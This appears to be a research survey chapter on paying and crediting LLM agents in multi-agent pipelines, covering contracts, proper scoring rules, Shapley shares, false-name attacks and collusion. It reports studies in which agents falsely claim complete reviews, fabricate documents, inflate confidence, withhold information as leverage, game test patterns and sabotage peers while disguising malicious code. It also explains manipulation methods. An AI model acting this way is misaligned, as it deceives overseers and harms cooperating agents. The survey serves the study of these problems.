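For a language-model agent, effort is mostly computation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a client who pays an agent a fraction α of its output's value. The client sees the answer's quality but not which model or how many tokens the agent used. Quality rises quickly with the first tokens, then levels off at a ceiling *M*, which is higher for better models.

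Each model has a threshold τ, which is higher when tokens cost more or improve the answer more slowly. The agent spends nothing if α is below τ, and otherwise spends enough to reach a quality of *M*(1 − τ/α). The client's best choice with a single model is α = √τ. If τ is 0.04, the client pays the agent 20% of the work's value and gets 80% of the highest possible quality. An agent that kept the full value of its work would reach 96%, but the client would have nothing left.

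A small share can also lead the agent to use the worse of two models. Suppose a cheap model has an accuracy ceiling of 60% and a threshold of 0.04, and a better model has a ceiling of 80% and a threshold of 0.10. The agent prefers the better model only if its share is above about 0.72. An agent that receives half the value of its work would use the cheap model, although the better one creates more value after costs.

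Sreenivas and Larson fitted their quality curves to openly available models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A simulated client and agent, both learning by trial and error, settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. Simple learning algorithms made the decisions, so the experiment is better evidence about how a profit-seeking vendor would behave than about how a language model responds to an offer of payment.

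### Paying to warn another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave language models a choice between their own reward and useful work for someone else. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, two agents each have a list of options with visible scores, and one option on each list is unsafe. An agent can't check its own list, but it can give up some of its reward to find out which of the other agent's options is unsafe, then post a warning on a shared board. In one example, an agent's options score 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe, so the agent needs the other's warning to know that it should choose the option worth 8.

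An agent that pays for this query also gives up the chance to answer a separate question for a reward of 0.35. To isolate the effect of credit shares, Malenfant scripted the other agent so that it always queried and the team succeeded only if the tested model queried too. The tested model's payoff was:

*U* = 0.35*L* + 0.15*F* + α*T* − *kQ*

*L*, *F*, *T* and *Q* are each 1 or 0, depending on whether the model answered the separate question, made the right final choice, belonged to a successful team and made a query, respectively. α is the model's share of the credit for team success, and *k* is the penalty for a query. *F* is 1 in either case, so querying earns 0.15 + α − *k* and answering the separate question earns 0.50. A model that maximizes only this payoff should query when α is above 0.35 + *k*. If the penalty is 0.10, the model's share of the credit must be above 45%. Querying was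 always worthwhile for the team, because success was worth 1 to the team and the combined loss from querying was at most 0.75.

Malenfant tested nine query prices and many shares, with 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often each model queried and the average gap between the predicted threshold and the share at which the model began to query more than half the time.

| Model | Average gap | Share 0.05 too low | Share at threshold | Share 0.05 above | All decisions where querying cost more than it earned |
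|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | none | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | none | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed the formula almost exactly. Opus also switched near the threshold, but it often queried when its share was much too low to justify it, so the small average gap makes it look more responsive to credit than it was. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time in every condition, so they had no threshold to estimate.

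All five models compared the payoffs correctly at least 99.7% of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain these differences. In its written explanations, Fable usually noted that querying would slightly lower its own payoff and gave the other agent's safety as its reason for querying anyway. The word "unsafe" may have influenced that choice. A model might be less likely to accept a lower payoff to give more mundane help, such as checking another agent's citations.

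Fable behaved very differently when both agents could choose for themselves and had to write their own warnings. It queried 56% of the time when queries were free and only 6% when they cost 0.15, and the team never succeeded. Low effort wasn't the only problem, since about half of Fable's runs broke the format rules.

Cooperation is riskier in this version because an agent's query doesn't help the team succeed unless the other agent queries too. With equal shares and a price of 0.10, querying is worthwhile only if the other agent is at least 90% likely to do the same. In larger groups, each agent needs to be even more confident that the others will query. Opus's query rate fell from 90% in pairs to 15% in groups of ten, while Sol's was still 96% in groups of ten.

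### Success without the effort

Rewarding a team's success can teach an agent to avoid the work meant to produce it. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a language model reviews scored attempts and rewrites its own instructions, to improve performance in the game. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The new instructions relied on a pattern in the test cases. The highest-scoring option was always unsafe, so an agent could choose the second-highest without any warning. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of the scores, success with the same instructions fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-scoring option was unsafe, it fell to zero. Muse with its original instructions succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time on those two versions.

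Skipping the query was sensible while the pattern held, because it saved money and the team still succeeded. But the perfect score is not evidence that the agents had learned to warn each other.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), rewards a query only if it improves the result. It makes four versions of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible scores can solve all four. For each version, it replays the game with the query and with the best alternative that doesn't use a query. The credit is the smallest improvement across the four versions, or zero if the query fails to help in even one. This is similar to leave-one-out, but it removes a single action instead of a whole agent. The method first trains querying, warning and using a warning separately, then trains all three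 together.

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time on all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time in the original game, but its team succeeded only 42% of the time because the agents often failed to pass on or use the information.

The credit formula can't fully explain these results. Suppose both agents query and succeed, for an average score of 0.55. If one agent stops querying, the score falls to 0.20 when its partner guesses wrong but rises to 0.775 when its partner guesses right. Because querying lowers the score in the second case, CREDIT gives it zero credit. All three of Opus's final sets of instructions had this pattern, so the separate training stages and other parts of the score must explain Opus's success.

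Under CREDIT, Opus also made unnecessary queries every time the lowest-scoring option was unsafe. An agent could simply choose the highest-scoring option in those cases, and none of the queries improved the result.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Some agents fail to help even when helping would not hurt them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated organisation for 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, which other agents often held. Asking and sharing were free, and the instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise total revenue. An agent's own revenue came only from its own tasks, so sharing neither helped nor hurt it.

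OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time. The weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and the best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated requesting and answering one at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. It reached only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. About 39% of o3's private reasoning entries mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

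The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its performance fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. If automatic requests only removed a source of mistakes, performance shouldn't have fallen. The model may have struggled to handle the number or format of the requests, which would make the drop partly a failure of competence.

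A $1,000 bonus for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output. The bonus came on top of task revenue and, with four pieces per task, could total $4,000 on a $10,000 task, so an operator with a fixed budget might not be able to afford it. o3's performance also rose by 83% when the instructions explicitly told it to ask for what it needed, send what others requested and submit finished work.

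### When credit shares change behaviour

A share of the credit can affect how hard a language model works only if the operator states it in the prompt or uses it as a reward in training. Calculating the share after the run has no effect by itself.

Sol and Nemotron fit the formula closely, which shows that some models respond to a share stated in the prompt. But Malenfant also asked them to maximise their private payoff, so they may simply have been following instructions. An operator that writes its agents' prompts could instead tell them to check for dangers and share what they find. Yadav and colleagues' results suggest that this often helps, although for o3 the bonus worked better.

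Holmström's theorem is also less of an obstacle in training, where rewards can add up to more than the output. A developer can reward every agent with the full value of the team's output, which gives each one a reason to make an efficient effort. Like equal shares, though, this reward doesn't separate one agent's work from another's.

The theorem matters most when separate firms supply the agents. A's vendor receives real money and pays for the tokens, and it can choose a cheaper model or set a lower spending limit without telling the operator. A model that would otherwise spend tokens to warn another agent can't do so if its vendor has removed the budget for checking.

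## Misreporting confidence and contribution

An agent that searches only half its sources is shirking. If it then tells the orchestrator that it searched them all, it is also misreporting. Either can happen without the other, since an agent may work as hard as it can and still overstate its confidence in the result. The remedies differ because a reward for more effort has to offset the burden of that effort. An honest report usually adds no burden, so a small reward may be enough, provided that someone can check the report and the agent has nothing else to gain by lying.

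In an earlier example, B's vendor gained 5 by exaggerating its running costs. An agent can also overstate its confidence in a finding, the quality of what it offers, or its contribution to the joint work.

### Claiming work that nobody did

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, such as a software repository or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the agent's tool calls. A file counted as read if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared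 with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

Delegation didn't make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, requiring the agent to use subagents produced more complete reviews, but the agent hid the gap in 83 to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model. An orchestrator's summary is therefore weak evidence of what its subagents did. These rates come from demanding tasks, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. No payment depended on the claims, and Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded agents for appearing to finish.

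In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that couldn't obtain a document sometimes wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested filename and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. A credit rule that relied on the agent's own account would reward it for finding a document it had made up.

Agents can also misrepresent what others did. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without knowing about one another. They began to sabotage each other's work, and some deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anyone who relied on the labels on that code would have blamed the wrong agent.

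Self-serving judgements can be much milder. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired agents in a foraging game in which the average of their two choices determined the risk and the reward. After each round, both agents divided the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, agents gave themselves 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.081 among people who played the same game. The experiment tested only Llama-3.3-70B. The agents also gained nothing by claiming more credit, so the bias could be larger where credit brings payment.

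An agent's peers may judge its accuracy better than it does. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents graded one another, and on a test of truthfulness the scores they gave each other tracked accuracy more closely than the scores they gave themselves. That advantage might disappear if the agents competed for the same payment, because each could gain by marking the others down.

An orchestrator can sometimes catch a false report by comparing it with others. Anthropic gave an agent overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and did not warn the agent that any source might be unreliable. As Anthropic raised that rate, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Comparison works only where reports overlap, and it can't verify an agent's reported confidence because nobody else can observe the agent's actual confidence.

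### Scoring confidence

An orchestrator may ask its subagents how likely their findings are to be relevant, then use the ones with the highest reported confidence. Let *q* be the probability that subagent A actually assigns to its finding being relevant, *r* the probability it reports, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the finding proves relevant and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 − |*r* − *y*| would reward exaggeration. If *q* is 0.6, an honest report scores 0.52 on average, while a report of 1 scores 0.60.

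A scoring rule is proper if an agent can't raise its expected score by reporting anything but its true probability. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) calls the rule strictly proper if every other report earns less. The Brier score is strictly proper, and one version of it is:

*S*(*r*, *y*) = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²

With *q* = 0.6, an honest report scores 0.76 on average and a report of 0.7 scores 0.75. In general, misstating a probability by *d* lowers the expected score by *d*², or by η*d*² if the operator multiplies the score by η.

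This guarantee fails when the report also determines whose work the orchestrator uses. Suppose O has room for one finding and B has reported 0.65. A would be selected if it reported 0.7. With η = 1, lying loses A 0.01, so A benefits whenever selection is worth more than 0.01. Raising η to 100 increases that loss to 1, but an agent that needs to add only 0.01 to its report would still lose 0.01. For any finite η, some agents can be close enough to the cutoff to gain by lying.

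Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with six agents competing for two places on each of 200 web-search questions. They fixed each agent's finding, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different reward rules. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher than when the question was repeated neutrally. Of the agents that had been below the cutoff, 95.8% now reported enough confidence to cross it. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

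Selection was worth 1 in these tests, equal to the largest possible Brier penalty for a lie. Exaggerating therefore raised an agent's expected payoff at almost any distance from the cutoff, and fewer agents would probably have exaggerated if selection had been worth less. In a separate test, a tool showed the agents the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff despite the Brier score. Agents that are better at calculating their payoffs may lie more under this rule.

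### Audited Pivot Scoring

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule called the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, which has four parts:

- Compensation: the operator subtracts the benefit of being selected, so selection alone earns nothing.
- Pivot charge: a selected agent pays for the value that the others lose because of it, judged by their own reports. If A takes B's place, A pays 0.65.
- Random audits: the operator checks some findings at random, including unselected ones. A selected agent earns the value of its place if its finding proves relevant. The operator divides each audited payment by the audit rate, which makes up for the findings it didn't check.
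- Proper score: every audited agent also receives its Brier score, again divided by the audit rate.

Suppose selection is worth 0.20 to A, the place itself has a value of 1, and A's true probability is still 0.6. The table gives A's expected payoff under three rules. The compensated score is a simpler rule that uses compensation and the Brier score but has no pivot charge or payment for relevant findings.

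| Payment rule | A reports 0.60, O uses B | A reports 0.70, O uses A |
|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Compensated score | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Under Audited Pivot Scoring, A loses 0.06 by exaggerating. Of this, 0.01 comes from the Brier score and 0.05 from being charged 0.65 for a place with an expected return of only 0.60. Without the Brier score, A would earn the same amount for reporting any number below 0.65, so the operator would learn only that A's finding was less promising than B's.

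Zhou and colleagues prove that the truth is A's only best report, whatever the other agents report. A's expected payoff is

*x*ᴬ*q* + (the others' reported value) − *H* + η × (A's expected Brier score),

where *x*ᴬ is the value of A's place, or 0 if it has none, and *H* is the most that the others could have achieved without A, according to their reports. The operator assigns places to maximise the total reported value. If A reports *q*, the operator is therefore maximising the first two terms of A's own payoff. A can't change *H*, and only the truth maximises its expected Brier score.

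A leave-one-out payment may not have this effect. If the operator removes A and leaves its place empty, A appears to contribute its full 0.6, although B could have contributed 0.65 in the same place. A would then always gain from being selected. The pivot charge avoids this by comparing A with the next-best agent in that place. In a database-diagnosis test, software chose the most profitable report for each agent. The orchestrator picked the same agents as it would have with honest reports in 19.3% of cases under leave-one-out payments and in every case under Audited Pivot Scoring.

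The theorem needs several assumptions. The findings must already be fixed, and their total value must equal the sum of their individual values, which fails if two agents found the same thing. Agents must care only about their average payoff in the current round. The operator must know exactly what selection is worth to the agents, which is hard if being selected also brings a vendor publicity or future work. Audits must not depend on what the agents report, and their verdicts must be reliable, which the judge models described earlier often weren't. The theorem doesn't cover collusion, and the payments needn't sum to what the client pays.

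Auditing less often saves work but makes payments erratic. Compared with full auditing, an audit rate of 10% raised the variance of payments 15-fold in the web-search test and 30-fold in the database test. The operator audited nobody in more than half of the rounds.

### Whether the pivot charge is worth adding

The compensated score comes from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), which studies experts with a stake in the decision their forecast will influence. It makes honest reporting the best strategy under the same assumption that the operator knows the benefit exactly. Agents that calculate their payoffs perfectly will report truthfully under both rules.

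Real models did slightly better with the simpler rule on most measures. With the payoff tool, the compensated score produced the same selection as honest reports on 92.5% of questions, compared with 85.5% for Audited Pivot Scoring. The average misstatement was smaller, at 0.007 compared with 0.014. But fewer agents crossed the cutoff under Audited Pivot Scoring, 0.8% compared with 2.1%.

When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the calculated payoffs, the wrong selection occurred in 11.2% of cases with the pivot charge, compared with 18.6% under the compensated score. Suppose A's true probability is 0.64 and it reports 0.66 to overtake B at 0.65. This lowers A's expected payoff by only 0.0004 under the compensated score but by 0.0104 with the pivot charge, so a small miscalculation is less likely to make the lie look profitable.

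The same applies if the operator misjudges the benefit of selection. With a 5% error, Audited Pivot Scoring still produced the right selection in 46.5% of cases, while the compensated score did so in about 15%. The pivot charge is therefore most useful to an operator that is unsure of the benefit, although being right less than half the time is a poor basis for payment. If the benefit is known and agents can look up their payoffs, the simpler rule seems better.

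### Manipulating the tests behind a Shapley value

Contributors can also distort the value function itself if they supply the inputs for the tests. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that train a model together without showing one another their data. To value each block of data, a server retrains the model on many combinations of blocks. The server can't see whether a firm uses the blocks it was asked to use.

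A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the coalition values, so a firm can work out which tests it wants to go well. Suppose an attacking firm owns four of the 12 data blocks, or a third. If a test uses four blocks and two are the attacker's, a good result raises the attacker's Shapley value, so the attacker secretly adds its other data to the test. If a test uses six blocks and only one is the attacker's, a good result lowers the attacker's Shapley value, so the attacker corrupts its block. The final model is unaffected because the firms have already trained it.

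In tests with three firms, this attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106 to 210%, and the other firms lost exactly what the attacker gained. The attacker's leave-one-out values rose by a factor of more than 50, though they started very small. The attacker corrupted its remaining data whenever one of its blocks was missing, so every block looked essential. Using the distorted values to select data also reduced accuracy, which in one setting fell from 89.9% to 83.5% for a model trained on the two highest-valued blocks.

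Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, first calculates a Shapley value for each firm, using only tests in which each firm contributes all its data or none. It then divides each firm's value among that firm's blocks. A good result in a test that includes a firm can now only raise that firm's total, so the firm has no reason to corrupt its data. The method stopped the attack completely in the experiments.

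The proof assumes that the data a firm used for the real model is the best it has. The equivalent assumption is easier to violate in a pipeline. If each agent counts as one block, Truth-Shapley is the ordinary Shapley value. Suppose A's vendor switches to a better model whenever the operator tests O and A without B, raising *v*(OA) from 60 to 84. A's share of the 90 rises from 20 to 24 and O's from 50 to 54, while B's falls from 20 to 12. The operator can make this harder by running the tests itself on a fixed version of each agent. All of these attacks leave the list of contributors unchanged. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) distinguishes such attacks from those that use false identities.

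### Reputation when nobody can check

Sometimes an operator can't audit claims and must rely on complaints alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings. The models were instructed to be honest, but under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of the features they added were false.

Yang and colleagues' rule, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation after each round by

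*c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *r* is now the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, *D* is its complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that honest sellers receive by mistake. The factor λ makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and so complain less often about each lie. With the paper's values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a complaint rate of 10% costs a seller with no reputation 0.025*c* and one with a perfect reputation 0.115*c*.

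Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 89% when the rule forgave no complaints. Liars sold less, which protected buyers, but the penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. That changed only when software also added a note after each loss of reputation, prompting the models to reconsider what they had done. When that note stayed in the model's context, false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. Explaining the reputation rule in every prompt was much less effective, and about half of the added features were still false.

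CARP depends on complaints that identify the seller. A client who complains about a pipeline's report usually doesn't know which agent caused the problem, and penalizing every agent would punish A for B's lie. Anthropic also notes that agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose". The rating would therefore have to belong to the vendor, but the vendor could try to start again under a new name if its rating fell.

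## Splitting, copying, merging and sabotage

A vendor that can register a new name after a bad rating can also use several names at once. In false-name manipulation, one contributor raises its total share by adding extra identities, which computer scientists often call Sybils. The attack works even if every coalition's value is measured accurately, because it changes the list of contributors without changing the work.

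### Splitting and copying an agent

Suppose A's vendor splits its searcher into two agents, one that holds the password to a database and one that writes the queries. Neither can find anything without the other, so the vendor's total rises from 20 to 25, just as it did when A and its search engine were counted separately. If O instead splits into a planner and a reviewer, both of which are needed, its total rises from 50 to 65 and each worker's share falls to 12.5.

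Each further split raises these totals by less. With three necessary parts, A would get 27 and O would get 72. As the number of parts grows, A's total approaches 30 and O's approaches 90, which are their leave-one-out contributions. This happens because a split agent adds nothing until its last part joins, and when there are many parts, the last one almost always joins after all the other agents.

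Running identical copies of an agent pushes their combined total towards what the agent could earn alone, because one of many copies almost always joins before all the other agents and the later copies add nothing. A can earn nothing without O, so running copies of A lowers its total. If the operator runs O itself and divides the 90 between the workers only, each worker can earn 60 alone, and copying raises a worker's total while splitting doesn't.

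| Who shares the 90 | A's total with one identity | Two halves, both needed | Two identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, A and B | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| A and B only | 45 | 40 | 50 |

Leave-one-out is even easier to exploit by splitting. The team loses 30 if either half of A is removed, so each half is credited with 30 and A receives 60 in total. Under the raw Banzhaf value, A gains nothing by splitting or copying itself when all three agents are contributors, because it receives 22.5 as one identity and 11.25 for each of two.

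That protection can disappear if the operator scales the Banzhaf values to match the payment. Before the split, the values add up to 97.5, so scaling them to 90 reduces A's share to about 20.8. After A splits into halves, they add up to 90 without scaling, and A keeps the full 22.5. Burnat and Davidson warn that scaling can turn a loss from splitting into a gain.

### Why exact Shapley shares cannot prevent splitting

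Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley shares to the reported identities and also make false names unprofitable in every game. One counterexample is enough to prove this. Suppose a job is worth 90 and needs both A and B, so the rule must pay each of them 45. If A splits into two identities that are both needed, the rule must pay each of the three identities 30, and A collects 60 instead of 45.

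*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) had already used the same example to prove a stronger result. The proof assumes only symmetry and full allocation, which together require shares of 45 each before the split and 30 each after it. The nucleolus and equal division therefore fail in the same way.

In a job that needs *n* identities, an agent that splits into *k* necessary parts multiplies its Shapley share by *nk*/(*n* + *k* − 1). In the two-agent job, a second identity adds 15 to A's share, a third adds 7.5 and a fourth adds 4.5. A fee of 10 for each extra identity would stop A at two identities. An honest vendor with several useful agents would also pay the fee.

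Splitting may otherwise take very little effort. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig, 2023) describes a way to do it on a blockchain, where one transaction sets a switch and a second runs only if the switch is on. Software agents could use the same method.

A rule can resist splitting if it gives up full allocation, but it may then leave most of the money unpaid. Suppose it pays each of *n* necessary identities the same amount. Splitting one identity into two is unprofitable only if two of the new shares total no more than one of the old shares. Each share must therefore fall by at least half with every extra identity, so the total can't exceed *n*/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the job's value. That is half the value for four identities and about 2% for ten. Mazorra Roig shows that the Banzhaf value is the only symmetric and additive rule that reaches this limit and pays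 null players nothing. In other games, including the running example, the Banzhaf value can pay out more than the job is worth.

### Merging and other forms of collusion

Contributors can also gain by merging. If A and B merge, their total rises from 40 to 45. The Owen value produces the same increase when one vendor owns both.

*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) shows that agents can gain by merging even when no agent becomes less useful as the team grows. In its example, one agent alone earns 1, two together earn 3, three earn 6 and all four earn 9. Each agent's Shapley value is 2.25, but two agents that merge receive about 4.67 in total instead of 4.5.

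No useful symmetric rule can make both splitting and merging unprofitable. Mazorra Roig calls this a trilemma between symmetry, Sybil-proofness and collusion-proofness. Suppose a job needs four agents and the rule pays each of them *x*. If neither splitting nor merging is profitable, a group must receive the same total whether or not it merges. If three of the agents merge into one, the merged agent must therefore receive 3*x*, and symmetry gives the remaining agent 3*x* too.

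The three agents could also merge in two steps. When the first two merge, they receive 2*x* together, and by symmetry each of the other two agents also receives 2*x*. When the merged agent then joins with one of these, the pair must receive 4*x*. The final team is the same as when all three merge at once, so 3*x* = 4*x*. Therefore *x* = 0, and the rule must pay nothing.

An operator may be able to prevent either splitting or merging in a narrower set of games. Knudsen and Østerdal find a rule that resists splitting when every agent earns something alone and adds at least as much to larger teams as to smaller ones. Another of their rules resists merging in games with increasing returns. They prove that, even in these games, no rule can resist both splitting and merging if it always distributes the full value and doesn't depend on the agents' names.

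The Shapley value prevents some forms of collusion. Suppose O and A claim that O could earn 12 of their 60 alone, so the operator records *v*(O) = 12 and *v*(OB) = 72. The claim doesn't change how much B adds to each coalition, so B's share stays at 20. O gets 56 and A gets 14, but their total is still 70. O and A would also lose by understating their joint value, since reporting *v*(OA) = 50 would raise B's share to about 23.3.

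Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, prove that with three or more contributors, only the Shapley value has both of these protections and also satisfies full allocation, symmetry and the null player axiom.

The protection ends once the colluders can change what an outsider appears to contribute. If O and A persuade the operator that O and B earn only 48, B's share falls to 18 and O and A together gain 2. Basteck and Huettner show that equal division is the only symmetric rule that allocates the full value and also resists this kind of manipulation. But under equal division, A could raise its total from 30 to 45 by using a second name.

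Colluders can also change how they work together without affecting the payments. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) shows that four agents can do this under the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and similar averages of marginal contributions. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn an extra 10 together, and so do agents 3 and 4. If agent 1 switches to working with 3, and 2 with 4, each agent still receives an extra 5. An operator who sees only the payments can't tell which agents depend on each other.

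### Paying for skills instead of identities

Yokoo and colleagues also consider dividing the value among skills and paying each agent for the skills it declares. Splitting and merging then don't change the total payment, because a skill earns the same amount whichever agent declares it. But an agent can gain by hiding a skill. Suppose one vendor owns both of the interchangeable searchers from the earlier example, in which O gets 60 and each searcher gets 15. The vendor receives 30 if it declares both and 45 if it hides one, because O then seems to have no alternative to the other.

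Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, prove that no rule can at once pay out the full value, give useless skills nothing and never reward an agent for hiding skills. Suppose a job worth 90 needs either skills *a* and *b* or skills *c* and *d*. If only *a*, *b* and *d* are on offer, *d* is useless, so *a* and *b* must receive the whole 90. An agent that owned *a*, *b* and *c* could create this situation by hiding *c*. To avoid rewarding that, the rule must pay those three skills at least 90 in total when all four are on offer. The same holds for every other set of three. The payments to the four sets therefore add up to at least 360, which counts each skill three times, so the rule would have to pay at least 120 for a job worth 90.

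Their alternative weakens the axioms. The operator calculates Shapley values once for the full list of possible skills, then divides whatever the declared skills earn in proportion to those values. If the vendor hides one searcher, it gets 90 × 15/75 = 18, less than the 30 it would get by declaring both. But a vendor that really has only one searcher also gets 18, even though O can't work without it. The operator also needs a complete list of skills in advance, which is unrealistic if the orchestrator creates subagents during the run.

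### Testing whether copying and sabotage pay

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) argues that Shapley rewards discourage competition between agents. It claims that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing, and that sabotage doesn't raise an agent's own share because it reduces the total to be divided. The paper offers no proof or experiment to support this, and the running example contradicts the claims about both duplication and sabotage.

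Suppose A deletes the index that B searches. The report's value falls from 90 to 60, and B no longer contributes anything. O and A now get 30 each, which is 10 more than A got before. A gains because the workers' findings overlap and it no longer has to compete with B. If the findings complemented each other and the report were worth 150 with both, the sabotage would reduce A's share from 40 to 30.

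Now suppose O and A work without B, produce a report worth 60 and receive 30 each. B then joins with a saved copy of A's findings. The report is still worth 60, but O could produce it with either worker, so *v*(OA) = *v*(OB) = *v*(OAB) = 60. The Shapley values are 40 for O and 10 for each worker. B receives 10 without improving the report, and A loses 20. O gains 10, so O's owner has a reason to bring in a copy.

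The claims by Yang and colleagues hold if the harm or the copying stops when the other agent is removed. If B only repeats A's messages during the run, it contributes nothing when A is absent, so its share is zero. If A only interrupts B while both are running, B still earns 60 with O in a test without A, and A's share falls from 20 to 10.

Yang and colleagues' proposed test would catch these cases. It replays the original run up to the removed agent's first turn, then has the remaining agents write new messages. But it wouldn't restore an index that A deleted before the run, or remove a copy that B had already saved. The operator would need to start every test from a clean state that A couldn't alter, and check where each agent's material came from.

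### Valuing clusters of evidence

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to calculate shares for groups of related contributions instead of for reported identities. Their setting is training data, where providers may submit the same examples under several names. The method has four steps:

1. Link items that appear to be the same, using evidence such as file hashes, similar content or a shared source.
2. Treat each group of linked items as one cluster, and replace duplicates in it with a standard version.
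3. Calculate Shapley values, or another weighted average of marginal contributions, with the clusters as the contributors.
4. Divide each cluster's payment among the identities that supplied it.

A provider gains nothing from using false names if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and if its identities together receive the same fraction of each cluster as it would under one name. Its payment is calculated by multiplying each cluster's value by the provider's total fraction of that cluster and adding the results, so the payment stays the same under these conditions.

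The second condition fails easily. If two providers share a cluster equally and one adds another name, that provider's fraction rises from a half to two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prefer to divide the payment according to the number of distinct items each identity supplied, as long as the attack can't change those counts.

In a test on an artificial classification task with eight providers, a provider that submitted duplicates under several names earned 1.74 times its honest payment under ordinary Shapley shares and 0.96 times under the cluster method. But a provider that split its dataset into three parts with no overlap still earned 1.61 times its honest payment when the cluster method relied on similar content or source labels. This fell to 1.00 times only when the owner of each identity was known.

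Lowering the similarity threshold raised the gain from splitting to 1.84, because the method then also merged data from independent providers. The right threshold for catching near-duplicates depended on the type of data. A threshold of 0.90 or higher worked on a set of images, but news text required 0.90 or lower.

A similarity check might catch two copies of one searcher, but it would not link the agent that holds a password to the agent that writes queries, because their outputs are nothing alike. The operator would have to link those two through a contract or billing account. Treating them as one contributor would return A's share to 20. However, grouping every agent by owner would also give a vendor that owns both A and B the gain from merging them, even though A and B do different work.

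### False identities in agent markets

There are already signs of false identities in agents' reputation systems, although these systems don't divide credit. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and recording reviews of them on a blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its use on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source.

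| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no other reviews | Median cost of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

The standard stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can fund a new account and use it to review the agent. Shared funding doesn't prove this happened, since one account might fund many unrelated users. Xiong and colleagues also found large groups of accounts that reviewed one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or task.

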